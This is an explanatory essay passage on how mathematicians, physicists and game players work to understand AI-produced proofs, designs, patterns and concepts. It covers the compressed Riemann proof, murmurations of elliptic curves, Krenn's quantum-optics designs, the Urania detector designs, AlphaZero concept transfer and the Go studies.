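For the Riemann proof, the first was finished in a day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has made the most visible start on the second. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step explanation of the argument, which connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, both long familiar to number theorists. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

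Alpöge's note traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every solution, there are at most four solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, and finding one was a large part of the difficulty.

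Rubinstein wrote his explanation with help from three AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the 22 November version was 265 pages long and still incomplete, because several intermediate results lacked proofs that researchers could easily follow.

The fifth step went faster than anyone outside Anthropic seems to have expected. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines instead of 17.4 million. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in 26 eight-hour days.

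Sernau said he replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which turned the proof into one long argument. He then looked for simplifications and rewrote the result with new definitions. Definitions usually make a proof shorter, but here the old ones had concealed repetition across different parts of the code. Some parts also needed new arguments.

The volunteers had found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. The length of a formal proof therefore depends partly on what its library already contains, just as a paper can be shorter if its readers know the field. A number theorist would have less to learn than the 17 million lines suggested.

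Sernau's group also released a longer version of about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure and notes to guide the reader. In the original, only one of more than 175,000 files had any comments. Claude wrote all the code and notes for both new versions under human direction. When the two versions came out, no mathematician had read either from beginning to end.

Two other projects have produced explanations in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the *de Bruijn factor*, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. Measured in lines of code per page of the shorter explanation, the original code had about 15,000, but the compact code has only 66, not much more than fits on a printed page. The explanation is therefore hardly shorter than the compact code, though it may be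 easier to read.

AI helped write both explanations, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. They carry the same risk as OpenAI's paper, because Lean can check that shorter code still proves the theorem but not that an English explanation matches the code.

Tao has suggested developing a semi-formal language for mathematics, and processing Lean proofs to extract insight from them. When formalising a proof, mathematicians already use a "blueprint", which is partway between a paper and code. The Simons Foundation describes it as a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. A reader could use this map to find the steps that most of the others rely on. But those steps might be technical facts used throughout the proof, so a person would still have to decide which ones contain ideas.

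There has been some progress on the sixth step. A footnote in Alpöge's note suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne about equations over finite number systems. Someone posted an expanded version written by AI, which the mathematician Dingxin Zhang thought needed polishing. In *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, Zhang (2026) rewrote the argument to make it clearer, and says readers should find it easy to adapt to more general cases. Mathematicians already had three proofs of the theorem, so the new proof added no new fact, but a person has drawn a usable method from the work that led to the Riemann proof.

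Four days after Sernau's release, a group called Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof to a broader class of functions. An independent check found that its code compiles, but the code assumes three results from the literature, and nobody had yet confirmed that it states them correctly. The extension suggests that the method applies more widely, but it isn't evidence of how well people understand the method.

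The fourth step, naming concepts, has produced the least so far. The published descriptions of the Riemann proof mostly use existing names, such as "theta function" and "elliptic curve".

All this work takes mathematicians' time, and AI is producing results quickly. In May OpenAI announced a solution to a well-known problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October it released 706 results at once, which mathematicians nicknamed "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If two people needed two months to explain each result, all 706 would take about 235 person-years. Many are probably much easier than the Navier–Stokes proof, and AI can help with the explanations, but mathematicians will still have to choose which proofs are worth understanding.

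### Known tools in new combinations

Mathematicians have made progress with these proofs partly because they already knew many of the ingredients. Lei and Ren list earlier work on how short waves grow in a moving fluid, and on the instability that makes the vortex suitable. They also discuss *convex integration*, which uses rapid oscillations to produce a required average effect. Buckmaster and a colleague had already applied this method to Navier–Stokes. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex's dynamics restrict which oscillations the construction can use.

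On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many layers of flow to produce blow-up, but the total force was not smooth. Lei and Ren read the proof more closely and found that it differs in an important way, because its waves supply momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing, while in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method each layer amplifies a finer one. Understanding a proof includes working out what is new in it, and first impressions of what is new can be misleading.

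An earlier result about the zeta function is a clearer example of a new combination. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than five-twelfths. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) soon gave another proof of essentially the same result, based on older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined the methods in those papers 26 years before Claude.

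The reference list of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) includes another new proof, by Lamzouri, and an improvement by Knausgård on the original bound. Mathematicians were soon working with the machine's theorem as they would with any other. The missing step seems to have been combining known methods, which people can often appreciate once they see it done.

Systems trained on human writing are likely to find results of this kind, and OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked.

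People have begun to understand these proofs, even though some of the first versions were close to unreadable. But the proofs combine known tools in new ways, so they are weak evidence that people could learn a new kind of concept. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. From what Rubinstein has explained so far, Claude's proof looks more like a new connection.

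One step in the proof may be stranger. It uses theta lifts, a standard tool in number theory that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a problem about primes up to X, Claude suggested applying a chain of √X lifts, which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The step may be a familiar tool used an extraordinary number of times, or it may contain an idea that mathematicians haven't named yet.

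## Patterns, variables and designs found by machines

An AI-written proof contains an argument, however long. Other AI systems produce predictions, patterns or designs without one, so people have to find out for themselves why they work. They have done this fully in a few cases, partly in others, and hardly at all in some.

### A theorem about knots

In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, with several mathematicians, published work that used neural networks to find conjectures. Two of the mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford, worked on knots, which are closed loops of string. Mathematicians describe a knot by its *invariants*, numbers that stay the same however you pull the string. Some come from the geometry of the space around the knot and others from algebra. The team asked whether the geometric invariants could predict an algebraic one called the signature.

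A network trained on a large collection of knots predicted the signature well, so there had to be some connection. To find it, the team measured how much the prediction changed when they slightly changed each input. Three of the geometric numbers mattered far more than the rest. Juhász and Lackenby combined those three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that

|2 × signature − slope| < A × volume + B

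for some fixed numbers A and B. They then constructed knots that broke this rule, added another geometric invariant to the right-hand side, and proved the corrected version. A mathematician can now read the theorem and its proof without knowing that a network was involved.

Geordie Williamson, who worked with DeepMind on a different problem, described his part in The Conversation. He studies representations, which he compares to molecules. Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials describe what a representation is made of, much as a chemical formula lists a molecule's atoms. A network predicted these polynomials very accurately, but at first the team "couldn't tell what" it had picked up on. Looking inside the model gave them a clue, and they conjectured that the polynomials can be obtained from a much simpler object, a graph (a set of points joined by lines). The conjecture is unproven, but Williamson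 says it suggests a way forward on a problem that had stumped mathematicians for more than 40 years. The project took about three years from his first discussion of the idea with Demis Hassabis in 2018.

### Murmurations

The next pattern took longer to explain, though it was easier to state. It concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists count the solutions of such an equation modulo a prime p, which means treating two numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by p. When p = 3, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2. The right side is a multiple of 3 for all three values of x, and the left side is a multiple of 3 only when y is 0 or 2, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 solutions. A typical curve has about p solutions, and the discrepancy (p minus the actual number) is 3 − 6 = −3 here.

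The running total of this curve's discrepancies, added prime by prime, stays negative up to 97. The curve also has infinitely many solutions in fractions. Its *rank*, which measures how plentiful those solutions are, is 1, while a curve with finitely many has rank 0. Number theorists had long expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions modulo primes.

He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, recount how they found something this expectation doesn't cover. They had trained a simple model to guess a curve's rank from its list of discrepancies, and it told rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96 per cent. The two groups of curves therefore had to differ somehow, and an obvious first step was to compare their averages. The table gives the average discrepancy for 446 families of curves of similar complexity:

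| Prime | Even rank | Odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

On average, curves of odd rank have about two more solutions than expected modulo 13, but one and a half fewer modulo 53. The averages for thousands of curves form two waves when plotted, which reminded people of flocks of starlings and gave the pattern its name. More complicated curves produce the same waves, stretched over larger primes.

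People can see this pattern without AI, because it is an average that anyone can calculate. Experts at a 2023 workshop said that people could have spotted it in data from the 1950s. More sophisticated machine-learning tools also detect the waves, but He and colleagues found that the tools' output mostly reflects a sum that number theorists already knew about. The model contributed by giving people a reason to look at the averages.

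Explaining the waves was harder. The discovery dates from 2022, and by April 2023 Nina Zubrilina was lecturing on a similar pattern in modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves. She proved an exact formula for it, published in 2025. Other mathematicians have since proved results for several more families of functions. According to He and colleagues, mathematicians are still investigating what the pattern means, whereas people could check or prove the 2021 results fairly quickly.

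Mathematicians can also learn from families of curves without murmurations, because an explanation of the pattern has to account for those too. *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves* (2025) describes the same experiment on a narrower family of curves, where no such waves appeared. Every curve in this family is a variant of a single curve and, except at a few primes, has either the same discrepancy as the original or its negative. Averaging over the family therefore mostly means averaging plus and minus signs.

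### An experiment that seemed impossible

The physicist Mario Krenn has spent a decade working out why machine-made designs succeed. In late 2013, he and colleagues in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons in a particular way. Entangled photons share one quantum state, so measuring one determines the results of measuring the others. After weeks of failing to work out a design themselves, Krenn wrote a program, MELVIN, that combined standard laboratory components at random and calculated what each arrangement would do. It found a design within hours. Experimenters later built it, as *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports.

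Another of MELVIN's designs, in early 2016, puzzled Krenn more. He had given the program two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning that each photon has three possible states. He expected combining them to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the design went well beyond that. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* quotes his first reaction: "My program has a bug, because the solution cannot exist".

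He eventually realised that MELVIN had placed the crystals inside a device that splits and recombines light, which made them act like more than two crystals whose photons travel along the same paths. Physicists had used overlapping paths in simpler experiments in the early 1990s, but not for this purpose. In October 2016, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues turned this technique into a general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity*.

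Their simplest example with four photons uses four crystals. When a crystal fires, it sends one photon down each of two paths. Crystal 1 uses paths a and c, and crystal 2 uses b and d. Both produce horizontally polarised light. Crystal 3 uses a and b, crystal 4 uses c and d, and both produce vertically polarised light. Suppose two different crystals fire:

| Crystals | Photons |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One in each path, all horizontal |
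| 3 and 4 | One in each path, all vertical |
| 1 and 3 | Two in a, none in d |
| 1 and 4 | Two in c, none in b |
| 2 and 3 | Two in b, none in c |
| 2 and 4 | Two in d, none in a |

If one crystal produces two pairs, two of the four paths are empty. So when detectors on all four paths click, the photons are either all horizontal or all vertical, and nothing in the experiment can reveal which crystals they came from. That makes them entangled, although each crystal on its own produces ordinary pairs.

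People now understand this design by any of the usual tests. Someone who has followed the table can guess how to add more photons or more possible states, as Krenn and colleagues did. They also noticed that a common two-crystal source of entangled photons was a special case of their method.

They have also continued to apply the idea. Krenn's later program PyTheus produced a way to entangle photons that had never met, and it looked nothing like the method physicists had used since the 1990s. Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. His group checked the design mathematically, and a team in China built it in 2024. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the idea to more complex kinds of entanglement between distant places.

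Krenn's group also changed the form of the programs' output so that people could read it more easily. The physicists needed days or weeks to understand one of MELVIN's designs. A successor, THESEUS, represents each experiment as a graph and deletes every part the experiment doesn't need, and the physicists can understand most of the results almost at once. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to write a short program that generates designs for a whole family of problems. A physicist can then look for the general rule in the code instead of guessing it from examples.

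### Detectors nobody would have drawn

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes their lengths by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes Urania, a program that searches for better detector layouts.

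Urania starts with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable settings. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so the program can change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers instead of trying every layout separately. In about 1.5 million processor-hours, it produced more than 50 designs that in simulation beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors. The researchers had first tuned Voyager's own settings for each type of signal, which made the comparison fairer. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars collide was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect such events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times (4.1³) as large.

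Rana Adhikari, who had led the work on optimising LIGO, said the first outputs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". To make them easier to understand, the team had a program set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflecting and keep the change if the sensitivity barely fell. They then simplified the most promising designs by hand. In the neutron-star design, they gave up half the sensitivity for a layout that was easier to explain.

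Most of the designs they examined share one trick. LIGO splits the light of one laser between its two arms, while these designs feed each arm with its own laser. The light meets at a beam splitter in the corner, and two beams come out. If the lasers are exactly out of step, one beam carries roughly s + c and the other s − c, where s is the signal from the gravitational wave and c is plain laser light. A mirror sends one beam back to join the other, so the laser light cancels and the signals add up.

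The researchers tested their explanations by changing the simulation. In a design for detecting supernovae, they suspected that light was amplifying the signal by pushing on two mirrors with very low mass. They gave every mirror infinite mass, so that light could no longer move it, and the signal became about a thousand times weaker. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, from more conventional detectors.

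Explaining a design could still be slow. Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to understand why one design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre loop. The design probably relied on a method Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier for reducing quantum noise, which nobody had pursued in an experiment.

The published explanations cover three designs in detail. Krenn's laboratory acknowledges that some of the others remain partly mysterious, in a statement quoted in The Debrief's *"Scientists Don't Yet Fully Understand" These Intriguing New Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Klimesch and Krenn argue in a talk abstract, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, that physicists will need new tools to interpret such designs.

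These designs also have weaker support than a checked proof or a working experiment. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* acknowledges that nobody has built one, and that the search left out several sources of noise, such as the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions. Urania also produces designs that score well only because of gaps in its instructions. When the researchers tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, it produced detectors that worked very well only at those frequencies. A physicist who understands a design has a better chance of noticing such a flaw before anyone builds the detector.

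### Looking for a formula

Sometimes a network predicts well because it approximates a short formula. *Symbolic regression* is the search for such a formula, either from the network's outputs or directly from data. One common method starts with random formulas made from variables, numbers and operations such as + and ×. A program scores each formula by its error, with a penalty for length, then alters and combines the best ones and repeats the process.

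Suppose a network predicts how many bacteria there will be in a dish after x hours. Three formulas fit its first three answers perfectly:

| x | Network | 2ˣ | (x² + x + 2)/2 | (x³ + 5x + 6)/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 15 |

Testing the network at x = 3 rules out the second formula, and x = 4 rules out the third. But for any finite list of outputs, some longer formula will also fit. The penalty for length favours 2ˣ, which is right here because the bacteria double every hour. A short formula isn't always the right one, however. Also, if the network's outputs could be off by 10 per cent, nobody could tell 15 from 16.

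The program also needs the right variables. No formula can predict a pendulum's angle a moment later from its current angle alone, because the pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions, so the program also needs its velocity. In *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022), a program looked for the equations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. People had already converted the positions in a video into angles and given the program some prior knowledge of the physics.

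Even a good formula may lack an explanation. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter. The formula is short enough to read and use, and it fits the data better than the one people had devised. But Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it was "lacking the story about how you get there".

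### Variables without names

Hod Lipson of Columbia University helped create Eureqa, the equation-finding program that Arbesman wrote about. Like its rivals, Eureqa needed people to choose the variables. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues, including Lipson, tried to get a machine to choose them using only video.

A single frame of the video that researchers used contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. The researchers trained a network to compress the current frames into a much shorter list of numbers and predict the next frames from it. They then estimated how many independent variables the lists contained by treating each list as a point and counting its neighbours. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search distance finds about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it finds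 about four times as many, and with four independent variables, about 16 times as many.

The answer was four for the double pendulum, which is correct because its state consists of two angles and two speeds. It was six for a version with an elastic arm, which is also correct. The researchers had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that every position comes with a speed, so the method used some known physics.

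A second network then compressed each list to exactly that many numbers. For the double pendulum, Chen and colleagues trained another small network to recover the familiar variables, the angles and speeds, from the four numbers. Its estimates were typically off by about 10° for the angles and by about 90° and 130° per second for the two speeds. The four numbers therefore contain much of the same information, but none of them is simply an angle or a speed.

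If you know the sum and difference of the pendulum's two angles, you can work out both angles, so the sum and difference describe the pendulum just as completely. There are endlessly many such sets of variables, most of them far stranger, and nothing in the network's training favored the set people use. Even if symbolic regression found an equation relating the network's variables, people might be unable to say what the equation was about.

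Chen and colleagues also filmed flames, a lava lamp and an inflatable dancing figure. They had no accepted list of variables for these systems to compare with the machine's, and they left translating the machine's variables into ordinary physics for future research. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) improves on the method by making the variables change smoothly over time, whereas the earlier variables gave a highly disorganised picture of the motion. Smooth variables are easier to analyse, but people can analyse them without knowing what they measure.

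### Why some cases were easier

The difference seems to depend more on what the experts could do next than on having experts, since all these projects had them. Juhász and Lackenby could see which inputs affected the prediction, and Adhikari's team could change the mirrors' mass. Each change ruled out some explanations. People can also film a double pendulum from any starting position, but its machine-made variables still have no names, so being able to vary the input isn't enough.

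An existing theory helped in every successful case. Krenn recognised an experiment from the 1990s, and the detector team recognised optical springs and the Russian work on noise. Even then, recognising the connection could take months. A design based on physics that nobody had worked out would presumably take much longer to understand, and the people studying it might not know whether they were making progress.

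But mechanics already explains the double pendulum completely, so a missing theory can't be the problem there. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues let the network define its own quantities and did nothing to make those quantities recognisable to people. In the other cases, people had supplied the invariants, discrepancies, crystals and mirrors, and the machine found a surprising relation among them.

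Like the machine-written proofs, the successes mostly involve new combinations of familiar concepts. The video variables aren't strong evidence that people can't learn a machine's own concepts, because physicists have little reason to spend months learning a worse description of a pendulum. A better test would be to train people to use the machine's variables for flames and see whether they get better at predicting how a flame will move, much as researchers have tried to teach chess players ideas taken from a program.

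## Teaching people the concepts inside a model

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any useful concepts it learned that people lack are in its network, without names. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Extracting a concept from a trained model and teaching it to people is called concept transfer.

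*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity. Anyone looking for new ideas in the network therefore has to separate them from the many that people already know.

### From a network to a chess puzzle

AlphaZero combines a network with a search program. The network takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. The search program uses those estimates to explore lines of play and chooses the best move it finds. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations.

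Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in these activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. Suppose a layer had only three numbers:

| Weights | Score of chosen line (2, 5, 1) | Score of rejected line (4, 3, 1) |
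|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 3 |

Only the weights in the bottom row score the chosen line higher, so they might represent an idea behind it. A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, and the weights have to score the chosen line above several rejected ones at every step. Among the weights that do this, the method selects ones that are mostly zeros, which keeps out irrelevant information. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the weights have to score the chosen line below the rejected ones instead.

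The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. This gave them many candidate concepts, but some were well known and others applied to only one position.

The researchers first checked whether each concept was teachable. They collected other positions that fitted the concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in less than a fifth of them. They then trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on one concept could improve its play in such positions as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

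The other check was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the grandmasters' games 7,857. A concept passed if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its weights more accurately than the same number of patterns from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

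This is a reasonable measure of whether an idea appears in human games. But a grandmaster may know an idea and rarely get the chance to play it, so the players' reactions are better evidence of novelty.

### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described any concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

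| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could affect the average) of 0.12. By the usual formula, results that vary this much between concepts should have a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes luck harder to rule out than it would be with an error of 0.12. The gain is encouraging, but four players are too few to establish it firmly, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

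The study also had no control group for the grandmasters, although the researchers had compared their student network with one trained on random positions. Perhaps any 12 strange AlphaZero puzzles would have taught the players to look for strange moves. The researchers accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn comes forward to attack it. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and be better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn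 were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised people. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The players could explain individual moves. One said that a quiet queen move in another puzzle was useful because it stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance on the other side of the board. The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "not natural". But nobody stated the principle that linked the puzzles for a concept, although Schut and colleagues tried. They concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They do say that, in general, AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides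 of the board.

The grandmasters could therefore apply some of the concepts to new cases, which is part of understanding. Nobody asked them to teach a concept to another player, so we don't know whether they could have explained one.

### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Go offers much more data. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, it made one move that it estimated a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Professional players have studied such programs ever since.

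Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen. If those chances were 57 and 60 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The average score changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

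They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After the programs arrived, these novel moves appeared earlier in games and improved more than other moves did. Professionals' novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on average, but afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

Go players do not seem to have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. Their play also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game is unlike any earlier one. They also did better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

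These results rule out the simplest kind of copying, but not all memorisation. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner and can reuse them when the rest of the board is new. A player may also have memorised the program's second choice. Since KataGo did the scoring, the study measures how good the moves were, not whether players could explain why they were good.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), suggests that access to a program's analysis helped. AlphaGo's makers released only its moves, so players had to guess their purpose. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, listed candidate moves for any position, with the chance of winning after each and the play it predicted would follow. Among 357 Korean professionals, the gap in quality between human and machine moves barely shrank after AlphaGo's victory but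 shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release. The improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, with none in the long middle part of the game.

Shin, Kim and Kim say that Leela Zero revealed its "reasoning processes". That overstates what it showed, because a list of moves with percentages doesn't give a reason for any of them. Its advantage may be that players could try out their own ideas and see how the program would refute them. The grandmasters in the chess study couldn't do this, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding it.

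*Computers and chess masters*, which reviews this research, notes that players who were doing South Korea's compulsory military service and had no access to the programs did not improve significantly. This comparison strengthens the case that the programs caused the other players' improvement, although soldiers probably had less time for Go in general.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) also found that professionals improved most early in the game, where uncertainty was greatest. According to the same review, the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Feynman diagrams likewise spread mainly among physicists still in training.

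Go theory has changed less than this might suggest. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied more than 118,000 games going back to 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. Beheim concentrates on the first two moves, so players could still have improved a great deal in the next 50.

He also gives an example of how fashions in play can change without much understanding. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a particular eighth move that had a respectable record and was growing in popularity. It soon vanished from professional play. Players may likewise adopt a machine's moves because they trust the machine.

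### Controlled tests of machine teaching

Experiments on ultra-strong learning, the highest of Michie's three grades, compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't. They use programs that learn rules in logic from examples. Such a program might produce these two rules about families:

p(X, Y) if q(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)
q(X, Y) if father(X, Y) or mother(X, Y)

The program has invented q because it makes the rule for p shorter. A reader who realises that q means "parent" can see that p means "grandparent", but the program doesn't supply those words. Muggleton et al. (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found that how well people understood such programs depended on how complex the programs were and whether they contained anonymous symbols like q.

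In another experiment, participants could not learn a concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the machine's definition. So people can easily use some concepts that they would struggle to discover, which is what they need to learn from AI. However, the participants only had to apply the definition, not explain it.

The same approach can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), people learned simple two-player games, either by themselves or with a machine-learned theory. The theory helped if it fell within what the researchers call a "cognitive window", which roughly means that people could hold it in mind and that using it took less mental work than solving the problem without it. When a theory fell outside this window, people given it did significantly worse than those who had learned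 by themselves.

Even a true explanation from a machine can do this damage if it is too long or laborious, because it can take up attention that people could have spent working things out for themselves. If this also happens outside simple games, giving scientists a correct but unwieldy theory could set them back.

### New words for machine concepts

Anonymous symbols made the logic programs harder to follow, and the chess concepts had no names at all. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (who also worked on the chess study) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will need new words to discuss such concepts. If researchers describe a machine's concept only with existing words, they will tend to mistake it for the nearest human one. A good new word would identify the machine's concept at a useful level of detail, and people could reuse it instead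 of repeating a long description.

They propose training a new word into the model itself. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The method is:

1. Add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding of its own.
2. Collect examples of answers that have some quality, and of answers that lack it.
3. Use the new word in the request, and adjust its embedding until the model favours answers with the quality.
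4. Leave every other number in the model unchanged.

One such word let them control the length of the model's answers. Another gave them more varied answers when they asked the same question repeatedly. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, each word must draw on something the model could already represent.

This makes the model easier to control, but people had chosen both qualities in advance and already had names for them. The method would be more useful for understanding if it could reveal what an unfamiliar word meant. Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord tried this later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, by asking models to define the words they had learned. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one model's definition mentioned a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. That definition is close but inexact, because an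 incorrect answer can still be complete and coherent.

The researchers tested each definition by putting it into a request in place of the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed because they contained ordinary words that affected the model in much the same way as the new word, even though a person would see no connection between those words and the quality in question. A definition can therefore pass the test without helping people understand what the new word means.

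### Recovering a method from a network

People have sometimes worked out exactly what a small network does. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, about a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. You can also get this answer by adding angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

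The network had learned to do this with a circle of 113 positions. It turned each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, then combined them using identities that students learn in trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

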